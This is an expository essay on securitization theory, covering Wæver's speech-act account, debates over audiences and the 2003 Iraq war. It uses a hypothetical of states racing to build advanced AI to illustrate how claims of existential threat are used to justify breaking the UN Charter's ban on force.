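# Securitization theory and the suspension of ordinary rules under existential threat

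## Securitization theory and the rules it concerns

Securitization theory is a theory in international relations that explains how a matter becomes a security issue. Its central claim is that nothing is a security issue by nature. Someone with authority has to present the matter as a threat to survival, and the people whose agreement counts have to accept measures that the ordinary rules would forbid or delay. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver and the British scholar Barry Buzan developed the theory with colleagues in Copenhagen between the late 1980s and 1998. Other researchers have since applied it to migration, terrorism, HIV/AIDS and climate change.

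In securitization theory, the securitizing actor is the person or body that claims something faces an existential threat, usually from an official position. The referent object is whatever the actor says is in danger and has a right to survive, most often a state or a nation. The audience is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. The claim is only a securitizing move until the audience accepts it, when it becomes securitization. Acceptance gives the actor room to take extraordinary measures, such as rule by decree, secret surveillance or war.

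### The dispute over widening "security"

Securitization theory began as a response to a dispute over what security scholars should study. Buzan and Hansen (2009), in *The Evolution of International Security Studies*, trace the field to the years after 1945, when physicists, economists and other civilians joined soldiers in thinking about nuclear weapons. For most of the Cold War, scholars in the field studied those weapons and the Soviet threat. From the 1970s, as the nuclear relationship between the superpowers stabilized, some scholars argued for adding economic and environmental dangers. In the 1990s, others added threats to identity, food supplies and individual people.

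Traditionalists resisted changes to security studies. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) treats Stephen Walt as representative of them. He defined the field as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". Their opponents wanted to widen and deepen it. *Widening* meant admitting more kinds of threat, such as pollution or mass migration. *Deepening*, as *Broadening the Agenda of Security Studies* (1996) uses the term, meant shifting the focus from protecting the state to protecting individuals or the whole globe.

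Wæver had some sympathy with the first change and little with the second. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), the chapter that made his argument widely known, he used the example of a scheme by the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg that tied security to four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. Since almost anything can harm one of those needs, almost anything becomes a potential security problem, and the term no longer distinguishes security problems from others. Wæver accepted economic or political dangers as security problems provided they could, like military defeat, end a state's existence as a sovereign unit. Such a danger has to come first, because if the state fails to meet it, the other questions on its agenda no longer arise.

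Wæver also objected, mainly on political grounds, to applying the word "security" to new problems. Because the word has long been associated with armies and enemies, people who use it for a new problem tend to turn to the state for defence and look for an attacker. This is a poor fit for environmental damage, since most of it is unintended. Campaigners liked the label because it mobilizes people. Wæver noted that defence establishments also came to favour it after 1989, partly because new threats gave them a role.

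Both camps in the quarrel assumed that security threats exist before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. Wæver wanted to drop both assumptions, and Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, find his challenge to them already in a 1989 working paper, *Security, the Speech Act*. Against the first assumption, he borrowed from the philosophy of language the idea that some utterances, such as promises, are actions rather than descriptions. A government that calls something a security problem is claiming a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

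The 1995 chapter gives two definitions of a security problem that are hard to reconcile. The first is a development that threatens a state's independence so fast or so dramatically that the state can no longer manage by itself, which an outside analyst could try to check. The second is whatever the elites declare to be a security problem. Wæver says the first definition amounts to the second in practice because the elites apply the test, and he accepts that they can therefore easily abuse it.

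Eastern Europe's experience cast doubt on the second assumption, that more security is better. The communist governments tied public order to the survival of the system, so they could treat a strike or contact with the West as a threat to the state and use it to justify repression. Western supporters of détente tried to reassure those governments enough to remove that justification. In Wæver's terms, they wanted less security and more politics. He called this desecuritization, which means moving an issue out of the language of survival and back into ordinary bargaining. Baele and Thomson observe that the 1989 paper gave desecuritization more attention than securitization itself.

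*Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and the Dutch scholar Jaap de Wilde, set out the full theory. It treats security as a particular type of politics that can occur in many areas of life, and it combines Wæver's argument with Buzan's division of those areas into five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. The 1995 chapter had let elites securitize by declaration, but the book made success depend on an audience. The book also allowed referent objects as various as a religious community, an industry or the planet's climate, whereas the chapter had kept the concept close to the state, with society as the main exception. Bill McSweeney, a Trinity College Dublin scholar critical of the group's work, had coined the name "Copenhagen School" for it in *Identity and security* in 1996.

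Securitization theory studies what happens when people make and accept a claim of mortal danger. Whether the claim is true is a separate question, so the theory does not imply that threats are imaginary. In Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Video Interview Barry Buzan*, Buzan allowed that a society can be paranoid about a danger that hardly exists or complacent about a real one. His favourite example of complacency was asteroids. He said that astronomers knew roughly how often large rocks hit the Earth, several industries would profit from a defence programme, and Hollywood had made the films, yet no government had turned the matter into a security issue. He admitted that he did not know why.

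### From non-politicized to securitized

The 1998 book places public issues on a scale with three positions. A *non-politicized* issue is one that the state does not deal with and that gets little public debate. A *politicized* issue is part of public policy, so officials must make decisions and commit resources through the usual procedures, with debate and opposition. A *securitized* issue is handled outside those procedures because a securitizing actor has persuaded the audience that there is no time for them or that following them would be fatal.

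Issues move along the scale in both directions, and their position is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Societies treat road deaths as a given, but after September 2001 governments used the threat of terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war. The presence of soldiers doesn't put an issue at the far end either. Buzan said in the Canadian interview that when Denmark sent peacekeepers to Bosnia, it was ordinary foreign policy, since nobody claimed that Denmark's existence was at stake. Issues can also move back quickly, and in the same interview he recalled that the Cold War, which most people on both sides had accepted as a real threat, stopped being a security issue within four or five years.

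Securitization theory defines the step from politicized to securitized in terms of rules. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, quotes the 1998 book's list of the components of a securitization: existential threats, emergency action, and effects on relations between units "by breaking free of rules". She also finds passages that require only that the actor obtain permission to break rules, not that the actor break them. Either way, anyone using the theory has to be able to say which rules would have applied.

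The Copenhagen authors mostly had domestic rules in mind, such as parliamentary debate, civil liberties and limits on executive power. But *Københavnerskolen*, a retrospective written in Danish (Wæver, 2022), lists war alongside secrecy and surveillance among the measures that claims of survival have served to justify. A government that goes to war also has obligations to other states, and its own parliament cannot release it from them, even if the members are convinced that survival is at stake.

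### The ban on force and the reasons for keeping it

The main rule of this kind is Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations, the organization's 1945 founding treaty. It prohibits members from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. The Charter has two exceptions that matter today. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. The state must report its actions to the Council immediately. The Council may also authorize force when it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. This requires nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States.

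Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defense against an armed attack and does not list fear for the state's survival as a separate ground. Lawyers have long disputed how far a state may act before an attack, arguing in terms of imminence and necessity. Even on generous readings, a government must show something more definite than a rival's growing strength.

No police force enforces these articles, and a permanent member can veto any Council action against itself. To explain why states still obey the ban as often as they do, scholars of international law and politics have proposed several compliance mechanisms. These are processes that lead a state to follow the law when it might gain by breaking it.

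- **Retaliation and reciprocity:** a state that breaks a rule may provoke its victim to strike back, and may lead others to stop observing the same rule towards it.
- **Reputation:** a government known for breaking its commitments finds that other governments trust it less and ask more of it in later agreements.
- **Help with compliance:** many breaches come from unclear rules or weak administration, so clarification, monitoring and technical assistance can prevent them without any threat of punishment.
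- **Perceived legitimacy:** officials feel some obligation to follow a rule that they regard as clear, fairly made and applied alike to everyone.
- **Absorption into the state itself:** over the years a rule enters a country's statutes, military manuals and legal offices, until its officials come to see obedience as part of what kind of country they serve.

A hypothetical case illustrates both the theory and the law. Two rival states, A and B, are building advanced artificial intelligence. For some years A's government has treated B's programme as an ordinary policy matter, handled through export controls, research budgets and parliamentary debate about both. Then A's national security advisers tell the head of government that B is months away from a system that would let it dictate terms to A. They say that A would keep its flag and its seat at the United Nations but lose its independence.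 They propose sabotage. A's agents would corrupt the software B uses to train its models and, if that failed, blow up the power station that supplies B's largest data centre.

The advisers have made a securitizing move, with State A as the referent object and sabotage as the extraordinary measure. The cabinet is the first audience they must persuade. A's legal position under the UN Charter is weak because B has attacked nobody and the Security Council has not authorized any action. Lawyers could argue about whether corrupting software is a use of force, but destroying a power station on B's territory plainly is.

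In ordinary times, people inside A's own government would have resisted the plan. Defence officials would have pointed out that A's data centres are as exposed as B's. Diplomats would have asked how the allies would react and whether B would ever sign an AI agreement with A afterwards, and someone might have suggested talks to find out what B's system can do. The legal adviser would have said that the strike is unlawful, and some ministers would have felt that their country does not do such things. All of these people still hold their posts, but they now have colleagues who believe that in a few months there may be no independent State A left to suffer the retaliation, keep the allies or obey the law. If A's leaders share that belief, would any of these reasons still persuade them to follow the rules?

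## How a claim of existential threat works as an act

In Wæver's account, State A's advisers perform an act simply by telling their head of government that State B will soon be able to dictate terms, before anyone has touched B's software or its power station. To explain this act, he drew on the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures *How to Do Things with Words* were published in 1962.

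### Saying, doing and causing

Austin distinguished three things a speaker can do with a single utterance. Suppose a park keeper calls to a skater, "The ice is thin." He says a meaningful English sentence, which is the *locutionary* act. In saying it, he warns the skater, which is the *illocutionary* act. If the skater gets scared and heads for the bank, the keeper has also frightened him by saying it, which is the *perlocutionary* act.

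A speaker can warn, promise or bet by following a convention, but whether he frightens or convinces anyone depends on the listener. The keeper can issue his warning with the words "I warn you", but he can't frighten anyone with the words "I frighten you". In *How to Do Security with Words*, the Finnish political scientist Vuori (2011) makes the same point about "I convince you that you should do this", which is nonsense as an announcement. In *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, Vuori (2025) describes the conventional effect as a change in rights and duties. A promise, for example, entitles the listener to expect something that the speaker now owes.

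Austin asked whether such utterances succeed, rather than whether they are true. His *felicity conditions* require an accepted procedure, the right people in the right circumstances, and a correct and complete performance. Without these the act misfires. For example, a couple is not married if the person conducting the wedding has no authority to do so. Austin also required sincerity, but insincerity is only an abuse of the procedure and doesn't void the act, so someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it has still promised.

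Wæver classed "security" as a speech act, like betting or naming a ship. The illocutionary act is the claim to a special right. A speaker can make this claim without using the word "security", as when a minister says that the nation will not survive another year like this one. On Vuori's reading, the force of the act is what matters, and a speaker can also convey it in writing, with a gesture or with an image.

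### The parts of the claim and the conditions that help it

The 1998 book *Security* describes the claim as a plot with a threat to the referent object, a point of no return, and a way out if people act in time. State A's advisers supply the last two with a deadline a few months away and a plan for sabotage. Without the deadline, parliament would have time to deal with B in the usual way, and the cabinet would have nothing to permit if the advisers offered no plan.

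Vuori finds the whole securitization plot in the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks humanity is to catastrophe. Midnight represents the catastrophe, the few minutes left convey urgency, and the possibility of moving the hands back offers a way out. The image works only on people who know what the clock represents.

The book also lists three *facilitating conditions*, which make acceptance more likely. The claim should follow the plot just described, the speaker should hold a position of authority towards the audience, and the alleged threat should have features that make the claim easier to accept. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, quotes these conditions and criticizes them at length.

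The authority to make a security claim usually comes with office, though the setting matters too. Vuori contrasts George W. Bush announcing the end of major combat in Iraq from the deck of an aircraft carrier with footage of him denouncing terrorists from a golf course. Bertrand (2018), in *Can the subaltern securitize?*, argues that the theory's own concept of security shuts out people in subordinate positions. Some never get to speak, and others speak but no one takes their words as a security claim.

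The condition about the threat itself is awkward for a theory that holds that nothing is a security issue by nature. It seems to imply that tanks on the border in themselves help cause securitization. Stritzel noticed this, and also that Wæver later reworded the condition to cover things that people have historically associated with threats and generally consider threatening. Under that wording, the tanks help cause securitization because of what people already believe about them.

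Stritzel and Vuori both criticize the Copenhagen School for blurring facilitating conditions with Austin's felicity conditions. If a felicity condition is not met, the act does not take place. A claim that lacks a facilitating condition, such as an unpopular minister's warning about an unfamiliar danger, is still a security claim but is less likely to succeed.

### A special right and its price

Wæver calls the language of security a *jus necessitatis*, or right of necessity, for threatened elites. Someone who pleads necessity admits that there is a rule but argues that following it would have sacrificed something more important. Somebody else normally decides whether to accept the plea, but Wæver's elites decide for themselves. He quotes Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* in support, where the sovereign has a right to peace and defence and therefore to the means of securing them. The sovereign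 also judges what those means are and what stands in their way, and may act before peace has broken down. Wæver writes that opposing a ruling elite resembles a game in which the other player can change the rules at any time.

The claim extends to "whatever means are necessary" because Wæver models it on war. He borrows the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea that a fight over whether one side can impose its will on the other pushes both towards using everything they have. Only considerations from outside the logic of the fight moderate this push. The same reasoning also applies to the economic and political dangers that Wæver counts as security problems.

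Making the claim also carries a risk. If a government calls a strike a threat to the state and the strikers win, it has shown that it can't protect what it said it had to protect, which losing an ordinary labour dispute would not show. Wæver wrote in 1989 that the speaker risks some of its general sovereignty to fend off one particular challenge, and he compared the move to raising a bet. He thought the possibility of failure was as much a part of the act's meaning as the possibility of success.

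### Détente and the collapse of 1989

Wæver developed the idea through the case of Europe between 1960 and 1990. Nuclear weapons had made war between the blocs too dangerous to use as a means of change. Inside the Eastern bloc, governments could put down almost any challenge, if necessary with the help of "friends with tanks". The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss concluded that neither war nor revolution could alter the situation. Any change therefore needed some consent from the people in power.

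Western governments were fairly safe from their own citizens and used "security" mainly for military matters. Eastern governments applied the term much more broadly because they feared popular unrest. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, described the policy of reassuring Eastern governments as stabilizing the status quo in order to overcome it.

Wæver reads much of the period's diplomacy as bargaining over how far the Eastern governments' security claims could extend, though nobody expected the governments to give up those claims altogether. The "third basket" of the 1975 Helsinki Accords dealt with human contacts and the flow of information between the blocs. In his terms, the parties were negotiating how far an Eastern government could use extraordinary instruments to restrict such contacts and information. Activists and diplomats could keep a challenge small enough not to trigger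 a security response, or they could negotiate a higher threshold for that response.

In 1989 the claim stopped working. Many observers noted that the regimes collapsed from the centre rather than being slowly pushed out by opponents. Wæver grants that dismal economic results were necessary for this, but he thinks they were not sufficient, since the regimes had long lacked legitimacy. In earlier crises the ruling party had sacrificed the old leader, and a new one had called for the restoration of order. Loyal officials rallied to the official account because it came from the top of the party, and whether it was true hardly mattered. In the final crisis nobody wanted to take the position from which the call had to come. Wæver calls this the failure of a speech act and admits that it surprised him, even though he had written about such failures earlier that year.

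His explanation fits the speed of the collapse, but so does a simpler one. Mikhail Gorbachev's government had signalled that Soviet troops would not rescue its allies, and Wæver himself says that a security claim requires the means to block the danger. Party leaders who declined to call for order may have stopped believing in such calls, or they may have known that Soviet troops would not come. The case is not enough to decide between these explanations, but the second relies much less on speech-act theory.

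### Whether the theory can tell real threats from invented ones

If the test of a claim is whether it succeeds, the theory seems to offer no way to tell a real threat from one that a government has made up. It would help neither citizens who suspect their leaders of lying nor leaders trying to alert a complacent public to a real danger.

Wæver replies that critics who accuse elites of presenting their own interests as national security assume that someone could define authentic security without the elites, by consulting the people's objective interests. He says that all such attempts have failed. This answers less of the criticism than he suggests, because even if it may well be impossible to define a nation's objective interests, an inspector can still find out whether a particular warehouse contains chemical weapons.

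A better reply is that even when a danger is real, a government chooses how to present it and is responsible for that choice. Thierry Balzacq, one of the theory's main revisers, observes in *A theory of securitization* (2011) and its preface that traditional approaches blame leaders only for failing to deal with a threat. Securitization theory also holds them responsible for defining it as a threat. Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum* notes that Wæver called his approach "cynical" in 1989 and "sceptical" in 2012. The forum describes the approach's purpose as making security claims look less innocent, so that the issues behind them return to political debate.

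Austin's distinction between misfires and abuses also helps explain how false claims work. An insincere promise is still a promise, and a security claim based on a falsehood can still lead to war. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British leaders warned of weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. Vuori, following the Italian philosopher Marina Sbisà, says that listeners assume a speaker is sincere until they have reason to doubt it, and that once a lie is proven, the speaker loses the benefit of that assumption.

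Analysts can use the theory to trace what a false claim does, both at the time and afterwards. A's cabinet would still need engineers and intelligence officers to find out whether B is really months away, and I doubt any theory of language could replace them.

### Whether the words or the circumstances do the work

Balzacq and Stritzel conclude that power and context account for most of the effect that Wæver attributes to the utterance. A president who says the nation is in mortal danger may start a war, but the same words shouted by a passer-by change very little.

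Stritzel points out that the 1998 book describes security in two conflicting ways on a single page, as a process of building a shared understanding and as an act that the utterance performs by itself. He traces the second idea partly to the philosophers Jacques Derrida and Judith Butler. In Butler's version, speech can create the authority it seems to rely on. Stritzel thinks the first idea belongs to an externalist theory and the second to an internalist one, and he sides with the externalist theory. In his framework, a claim succeeds when it fits what people already say and believe, and when the speaker is well placed to influence them.

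His example is organized crime in the United States, which officials built up into a national threat from the early 1950s to the late 1960s. The main securitizing actor, the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, influenced the flow of information from the background for much of that time. It could draw on stories from Prohibition, rumours about Italian gangs, and Hollywood's picture of a criminal corporation with a charismatic boss. These fitted an older religious and moral suspicion of New York and Chicago. It is hard to find one speech in this history that turned organized crime into a security issue.

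Balzacq objects that the speech-act version treats securitization too much like a wedding or a bet, in which the procedure settles the result. He argues that in practice securitizing actors try to persuade, using metaphors, stereotypes, silence and sometimes lies, and that their success depends on the listeners' dispositions and on how much power each side has. Some security problems develop with hardly any speech. *Securitization and the Construction of Security* (McDonald, 2008) cites Didier Bigo's work on surveillance and border control, in which officials turn an issue into a security matter through their daily routines.

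Vuori has defended the speech act against both critics. He argues that wanting to persuade people does not turn a warning into an act of persuasion. Speech act philosophy also included context from the start, since Austin required the right person and the right circumstances, and the passer-by meets neither requirement. Like Wæver, Vuori also objects on political grounds that if circumstances produce securitization, nobody is responsible for it. He would rather keep two inquiries separate. A scholar can work out from the words which rights and duties a claim is meant to change, but needs other evidence to find out whether it influenced anyone.

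*WMD, WMD, WMD* (2014) defends the focus on the utterance by treating security claims less as arguments than as the repetition of ambiguous phrases, such as "rogue states". It plays down the role of persuasion in getting an audience to accept these claims.

I think Balzacq and Stritzel are more convincing on why some claims succeed and others fail. Vuori concedes a good deal to them in his 2011 thesis, where he says that most securitizing moves have to be argued for and makes the effect on listeners the test of success. But persuasion alone doesn't explain why frightened people come to think that a rule no longer binds. A public can be terrified of an epidemic and still expect parliament to vote on every measure. Fear leads to an exemption from the rules only if someone claims one, and this is the part of the process that Wæver's theory describes best.

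### Security claims in China

Stritzel also asks what roles the speaker and the audience have when the speaker is a dictator. A government that can arrest its opponents without public consent would seem to have little need to argue that its actions are necessary. Vuori (2008) extended the theory to such governments in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation*, and in his thesis he tests it on four episodes in the People's Republic of China.

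Vuori argues that winning approval for an emergency measure is only one of several things a security claim can do. He distinguishes five uses: putting an issue on the agenda, justifying future acts, deterring opponents, controlling people's behaviour, and justifying what the government has already done. A single campaign may serve several of these purposes in turn. A claim can also succeed without winning consent. For example, a claim meant to stop people from protesting succeeds if it keeps them silent.

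Some important listeners are inside the regime. In May 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, defence minister Lin Biao made his case to an enlarged meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, before the campaign went public. In 1999 the party treated the spiritual movement Falun Gong as a threat both internally and in public. Vuori notes that factions have used security claims against each other, so even a leader who doesn't need voters' support may have rivals to defeat.

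Such claims can also fail later. In April 1976, crowds gathered in Tiananmen Square to mourn the premier Zhou Enlai and to criticize the party's radicals. The leadership called the protest a "counter-revolutionary political incident" and suppressed it. By October the leading radicals were under arrest, and in 1978 the party reversed its verdict on the protest. Vuori treats the reversal as a failure of the politics of securitization. His later article explains that a claim can succeed as an act, giving an issue the status of a security matter, and still turn out badly for those who made it.

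In the spring of 1989, students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing. On 26 April the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, condemned their movement as "turmoil". Party leaders disagreed over that description, and the students kept protesting. The government declared martial law in May, and in early June the army cleared the square by force, killing at least hundreds of people. On 9 June Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, defended the operation in a speech to the commanders of the martial-law troops. He no longer needed permission for the operation, but he would still need the army's loyalty.

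## Whose acceptance the claim needs

In securitization theory, the commanders Deng addressed were an audience. The 1998 book *Security* makes securitization depend on an audience's acceptance, but it gives little guidance on who has to accept the claim, how they do so, or how a researcher could tell that they have.

### Gaps in the original account

Léonard and Kaunert (2011), in *Reconceptualizing the audience in securitization theory*, point to a contradiction in the book. In one passage the audience decides whether securitization succeeds, but three pages later the actor decides whether to handle something as an existential threat. The book lists typical actors, including political leaders and pressure groups, but gives no example of an audience. Acceptance doesn't have to come from free discussion. The threat only has to "gain enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but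 readers can't tell from this how much resonance is enough.

In a 2003 draft paper, Wæver wrote that the audience varies with the political system and the issue, although people tend to picture it as the whole citizenry. He also conceded that Western democracies may have shaped the original theory too much.

Even when the audience is known, its acceptance is hard to observe. A poll, a vote in parliament or the mere absence of protest might count as a sign. *‘Securitization’ revisited* discusses a proposal by Jackson, a scholar of trafficking in Central Asia, to treat a change in policy as the indicator, and objects that policies can change a little or a lot. A worse problem is that the proposal is circular. Acceptance was supposed to explain how the policy became possible, but if the policy itself proves acceptance, then every government that acts has by definition persuaded somebody.

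Several scholars have divided the audience into parts. Mark Salter, who studied Canada's air transport security authority, distinguished popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own rules about who may speak and what convinces. In his example, warnings about global warming in the 1980s and 1990s could succeed among scientists but fail with politicians and the public. Léonard and Kaunert reply that Salter leaves the settings unconnected, so it is unclear which one determines policy. They use the work of the political scientist John Kingdon, who described policy-making as three largely independent streams: problems, policy proposals and politics. An actor has to persuade different people in each stream, but all of these people take part in making a single policy.

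For decisions about force, Vuori's simpler test works better. He proposed that an audience must be able to give the actor what the actor wants. *‘Securitization’ revisited* uses the term *enabling audience* for the group whose agreement ultimately empowers someone to act. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) add two ways a group can gain that position. A *formal audience* has it under the state's rules, while a *political audience* has it because the actor or the group itself believes that the group's consent matters.

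### What each audience can give or refuse

The people closest to a leader control the means of acting on the claim. Intelligence officials vouch for the evidence, ministers approve the plan, lawyers advise on whether it is legal, and commanders carry it out. Any of them can also delay, leak or resign.

A legislature can supply legal authority and money. In October 2002 the United States Congress authorized President Bush to use force against Iraq, by 296 votes to 133 in the House of Representatives and 77 to 23 in the Senate.

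The public cannot authorize anything directly, but it can influence politicians. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes experiments that Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo ran on members of the Israeli parliament. The members were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. So public opinion may affect how legislators vote even if no minister consults a poll.

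Allies can offer troops, bases and airspace, or refuse them. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament failed to approve the passage of American ground troops, and the United States had to give up its plan for a large invasion force from the north. An ally can also adopt the claim and make it at home. The Bush administration tried to win over the governments of both Tony Blair and the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder. Blair presented Iraq to his own country as a security threat, and Schröder declined to. *To Securitize or Not to Securitize* (2024) attributes this difference to the two men's individual choices. The roles are easier to assign within NATO and the European Union. According to Floyd's *Collective securitisation in the EU* (2018), Sperling and Webber treat the organization as the securitizing actor and its member states as the audience.

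Only the Security Council can lift the UN Charter's ban on force. But the Council has no army, and a government that already has troops and bases can use force without its approval.

### Britain and the invasion of Iraq

The British public and Parliament responded differently to Blair's case for invading Iraq in 2003. Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, uses the British decision to invade to distinguish two kinds of support. *Moral support* is agreement that a security threat exists, and the general public can give it. *Formal support* is agreement to the extraordinary means of dealing with the threat, and in this case Parliament gave it. Roe assigns them to successive stages, which he calls identification and mobilization, and concludes that formal support matters more.

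Hayes recounts in *British political identity and Iraq* that Blair and his ministers spent about a year making the case for war. They warned of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction and argued that these might reach terrorists. Democratic Audit's *Public opinion, legitimacy and Tony Blair's war in Iraq* (2017) draws on ICM and YouGov polls taken between January 2002 and March 2003, when most respondents opposed using force most of the time. The essay calls Blair an "executor", the political scientist Douglas Foyle's term for a leader who thinks public support is desirable but not necessary.

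*‘Securitization’ revisited* summarizes Roe's case as one in which Blair went to war without the public's moral support. These polls are weak evidence for that, because they asked about the measure, military action, rather than the threat. A respondent could believe that Iraq had the weapons and still prefer to leave the matter to the inspectors. Polls at the time also found much more support for a war with Security Council approval than for one without it, so for many people in Britain, accepting the war depended on the Council accepting it first. This fits Hayes's explanation, which rests partly on Britons' view of themselves as democrats and good international citizens.

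On 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion began, the House of Commons voted by 412 to 149 to let the government use "all means necessary" to disarm Iraq. Members had first rejected, by 396 to 217, an amendment stating that the case for war was not yet established. The amendment's supporters included 139 MPs from Blair's own Labour Party.

The word "formal" fits this vote only loosely, because a British prime minister could lawfully send troops to war without asking Parliament. According to the book *Public opinion, legitimacy and Tony Blair’s war in Iraq*, Blair felt forced to give members the chance to veto the invasion. In Wertman and Kaunert's terms, the Commons was therefore a political audience, with power over the decision because Blair believed he needed its approval. David Cameron also consulted the Commons. In August 2013 members voted by 285 to 272 against a motion on military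 action in Syria, and Britain stayed out.

It is also unclear what the members accepted in 2003. *Resort To Persuasive Authority* (2006) examines how the government used legal advice in the Commons to win support for the invasion, and warns that politicians who rely on legal argument must be convincing by legal standards. The government argued that earlier Council resolutions already authorized force. A member who believed this could vote for war thinking that Britain was keeping the rules, while another might have voted for it because the danger seemed to justify breaking them. Securitization theory describes the second member, but the division list records both votes the same way.

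Roe devised his distinction for domestic politics, but it also applies to the Security Council. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which recognized Iraq's weapons programmes as a threat to international peace and gave the country a final opportunity to disarm. The resolution was close to moral support. In February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution to clear the way for force. France announced that it would veto the text, and the sponsors struggled to find the nine votes they needed. On 17 March they abandoned the proposal without a vote.

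PERC's *Decision making disembedded elites and going to war in Iraq* notes that Bush and Blair went ahead without UN support but with decisive backing from their executives, legislatures and national media. The securitizing move succeeded if the test is whether the measure happened, but failed if it had to persuade the Security Council, the one body that could have released the two governments from the Charter's ban on the use of force. Partial success seems the fairest verdict. Enough people agreed for the two governments to order an invasion, but the Council's refusal left them relying on a disputed reading of its earlier resolutions. Acceptance at home did not settle the matter for good either. Four major public inquiries followed in Britain, the last of which produced a report of some two million words.

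Roe's study supports the conclusion that a democratic government can go to war without first winning over its public. It is weaker evidence that an audience agreed to suspend the rules, because Blair told Parliament that the rules allowed the war.

### Does the language of threat change minds?

The Iraq case cannot settle this question, because people heard the government's claims amid everything else that happened that year. *An Experimental Agenda for Securitization Theory* (Baele and Thomson 2017) argues for experiments, in which a researcher can vary the message and hold the rest constant.

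Fred Vultee's chapter "Securitization as a media frame", in Balzacq's 2011 volume, reports an early experiment. Vultee recruited 151 journalism students at a large university in the American Midwest. Their average age was just under 19, and about three-quarters were women. Each student read eight short news articles on border security or political violence. Vultee had edited four of them to present the events as a security threat and four to present them as routine business for the state. In one version of a story about a bombing in the Philippines, a police official said only "the terrorists" could have done it, while in the other he said the police were trying to trace the bomb.

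After each article the students said how far they agreed that the event threatened "our way of life", that the government needed to take extraordinary measures, and that their leaders would handle it properly. Vultee combined the answers into a measure that he called trust in government. The threat versions raised it among students who already supported the government and had a negligible effect on the others. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.027) but small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation left after removing the other effects in the model (partial eta squared = 0.033). When Vultee regrouped the students by how closely they followed security news, the average score rose by between 0 and 0.16 of a point, and the rise was not significant in any single group.

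The threat versions did not make students more anxious for themselves. Vultee concludes that such language creates a sense of danger to "us" rather than to "me". Students who opposed the government also remembered fewer details from the threat versions, as if they needed to know nothing beyond the mention of terrorists. Vultee sees this as an advantage for the securitizing actor, since opponents who stop reading carefully no longer take part in the argument.

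The combined score makes Roe's distinction hard to apply because it adds together answers about the threat, the measure and the competence of leaders. A student who came to see a danger but wanted no new powers for the government could have the same total as one who wanted the powers without seeing much danger.

McGillen (2021), in *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies*, separates the perceived threat from support for a response. Across four experiments, he found that the most effective messages first aroused fear and then reduced it. Messages that left people frightened led to more defensive reactions, such as suspicion of manipulation, and less agreement. This gives some support to the speech-act account, in which the claim presents a way out as well as a threat. McGillen also expected what he calls existential fear to matter and found that it did not. The term comes from research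 on how people respond to reminders of their own death, so the result is little evidence about fear for the survival of a state.

*I trust you, but I'm scared!* (2024) tested support for restrictive measures on a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Italians. The researchers randomly varied the type of crisis, its severity and the state's response, then asked respondents to rate that response. People who trusted the political system were generally more willing to accept restrictions, but trust made no difference among anxious respondents. This can be reconciled with Vultee's result, where the message worked mainly on people who already favoured the government, because his articles did not make his students anxious.

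Some other studies find that security framing increases acceptance of surveillance, while others find no change in views on refugees. Neither Vultee's students nor the Italian respondents had to judge an attack on another country or a breach of international law, so their answers are at best indirect evidence about State A's plan.

A change in public opinion may not decide whether an emergency measure goes ahead. McGillen opens with Donald Trump's 2019 television address on the Mexican border, which 40 million people watched. Trump called the situation a matter of life and death and asked for 5.7 billion dollars for a barrier. In a Harvard Harris poll, 51 per cent of respondents saw an escalating security crisis and 49 per cent favoured the barrier. Trump declared a national emergency despite this near-even split.

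### When only a few officials hear the claim

Trump made his case in public, but a government that acts in secret doesn't need to, and most of the possible audiences never learn that anyone has claimed a mortal danger. Covert action comes closer than most securitizations to *executive unilateralism*, the view that the executive has inherent authority to decide both that there is an emergency and how to respond. In her 2016 article on emergency measures, Floyd finds this view in the Copenhagen School's idea of the exception but thinks that few present-day securitizations fit it.

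In March 1969 President Richard Nixon began bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, a neutral country. The military kept false records of the targets, and the White House told only a handful of members of Congress. The full Congress learned the facts officially in 1973. The following year the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against an article of impeachment over the concealment. Until 1973, the effective audience was a small group of officials and officers, and a few legislators who knew about the bombing but had no vote on it.

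American law has since required presidents to inform somewhat more people. A president must approve covert action in writing and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, but in extraordinary circumstances may limit notice to eight congressional leaders. They can object but cannot veto the operation.

Analysts using securitization theory can treat such cases in two ways. They can count the few officials as the audience, as Vuori's test allows, since these officials can provide what the leader wants. The requirement of acceptance then becomes easy to meet, because the leader appoints most of them and can choose which of them to tell. Alternatively, analysts can hold that there is no securitization without a wider audience. This keeps the concept strict, but the theory then does not cover some of the most serious breaches of ordinary rules. The first option is better, provided that the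 analyst names the audience and asks how free it was to refuse.

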